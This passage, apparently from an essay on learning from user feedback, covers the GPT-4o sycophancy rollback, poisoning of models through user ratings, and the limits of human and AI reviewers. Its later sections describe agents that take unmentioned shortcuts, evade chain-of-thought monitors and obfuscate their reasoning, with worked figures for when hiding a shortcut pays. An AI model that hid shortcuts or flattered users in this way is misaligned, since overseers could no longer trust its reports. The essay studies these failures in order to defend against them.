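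Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed its release process. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and would treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It planned a trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

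Long-term satisfaction is probably the better measure, since a person who follows bad advice may regret it a month later. But data on long-term satisfaction takes time to collect, and some people never find out that the advice was bad. The sycophancy tests seem more important to me than the new weighting, because they don't depend on what users like.

### Users who mean harm

Some praise comes from people who want the model to misbehave. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when they read examples, they saw users praising models for answering requests they should have refused. Training on praise without checking what it was for will reinforce those answers.

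Users can also corrupt the signal deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that a single ordinary user's ratings could plant lasting falsehoods in a model while barely changing its score on a general test. A team that checks only for regressions on such tests could therefore miss an attack. Hillel and colleagues call for audits and more caution with unfiltered feedback.

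One defence is to require agreement between independent users before training the model on a lesson. This is safer when the company chooses the users. If 1% of users are hostile and the company picks three at random to review a proposed lesson, the chance that at least two are hostile is about 0.03%. If the company instead waits for three accounts to send the same feedback, one person with three accounts can meet the requirement. Limiting how much each account can contribute also helps, and may do little harm to the model's performance, since Jin and colleagues got better results when feedback came from many users than when the same amount came from ten.

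Voting can also reject good corrections. A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose may be the only user in a thousand who knows the right dose. Factual corrections therefore need to be checked against a reliable source, and those with serious consequences need a qualified reviewer. The reviewer should see the proposed lesson and some answers from a model trained on it, because it is hard to tell from a list of ratings what the model will learn.

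This review should come before training, because Pathak and Krishna's simulations suggest that removing one person's influence afterwards can be difficult even with good records. Personal preferences can stay out of shared training. If they go into the user's own rule store, a false or malicious rule mostly harms the person who wrote it. A rule file that a whole team uses needs more protection, such as the review the team already gives its code changes.

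### Failures nobody notices

Finding errors in a model's work is hard even for people who are looking for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics. They tried having people compare pairs of revised answers, as the AI judge had done, but gave up on doing this at scale because the answers were too long for people to keep track of small details and the topics required too many kinds of expertise. Even when the annotators only had to check whether a revision had fixed one known fault, they lacked the knowledge to judge 16 of 110 planted errors. They also couldn't guarantee that the revisions had introduced no new mistakes.

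Users have less time, and nobody tells them where to look. These annotation problems don't show what share of errors users miss, but a team can estimate that share for its own system, for example by planting known errors in copies of finished work, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did with answers, and counting how many the reviewers find.

Another way to estimate how many failures go unnoticed is to have two people check the same sessions separately. Suppose a developer finds 20 failures, a colleague finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The colleague caught half of the developer's 20, so the colleague's 25 are probably about half of all the failures. That implies about 50 in total, of which the two found 35 and missed about 15. The true number is likely to be higher, because a failure that one person overlooks is often hard for the other to see too.

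AI critics can help, but they also have blind spots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues divided planted errors into those Gemini 3 Flash could fix alone and those it could fix only with feedback. They then asked the same model to judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had removed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for the first group and 72.2% for the second. A critic is therefore least reliable on the errors where a human correction is most useful. A stronger critic did better than self-criticism: Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right Qwen revision in 81% of cases, compared with 68% when Qwen judged its own work.

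A critic can also use evidence that a busy person would skip, such as the reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models write out before they act. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that an AI monitor that read this reasoning could be far more effective at detecting cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could be a weaker model than the one it watched. People can then spend their time on the sessions the monitor flags, but they should still read a random sample of the others to find out what it misses.

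### Penalising only what people can see

Missed failures also affect what training rewards. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for finishing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. A simple version shows the problem. Let $s_h$ be the chance of success with honest work, $s_c$ the chance of apparent success with a shortcut, $d$ the chance of detection and $P$ the penalty, with a reward of 1 for success. The shortcut pays whenever

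$$s_c - dP > s_h.$$

Suppose honest work succeeds 60% of the time, the shortcut appears to succeed 95% of the time, and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 2. If people detect half of all shortcuts, the expected reward for taking one is $0.95 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.05$, so training favours honest work. But if they detect only 5% of the shortcuts that the agent doesn't mention, hiding one earns $0.95 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0.85$, so training favours hiding the shortcut over both honest work and an open shortcut. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 7 for training to favour honest work. If the agent got better at hiding and people detected only 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 35. Baum argues that better monitors help but lead to a cat-and-mouse game, in which more training can make the agent better at evading them.

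Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The reasoning contained fewer words related to shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged progress by the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the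 behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts, though it is only one comparison between small runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has also trained on written reasoning by accident.

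The penalty in Google's run was automatic, but human corrections can have the same effect once software turns them into rewards, because people also react to what they can see. Suppose an agent skips a failing test and says so in its final report, and the developer clicks "Dislike". The resulting update makes the agent less likely to skip tests, but also less likely to admit it when it does. If it stops admitting it, it will get fewer dislikes even if it skips just as many tests.

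Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward, as Google does, may not be enough to protect the reasoning. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial tasks where the penalty applied only to the model's output. A model penalised for mentioning there that it had cheated also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. If the same happens in real systems, correcting visible answers could gradually weaken a monitor that reads the reasoning, even if nobody trains on the reasoning directly.

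A team can guard against this by checking results as well as reports, for example with software that reruns the tests or lists the files left in a folder. It should also keep some checks and some human audits out of training, because training on them, like training on close copies of a test, can hide a problem. And it should avoid punishing disclosure. If the agent reports that it left three scripts behind because it wasn't sure the developer had finished with them, the developer can ask it to remove the scripts and still mark the report as helpful.
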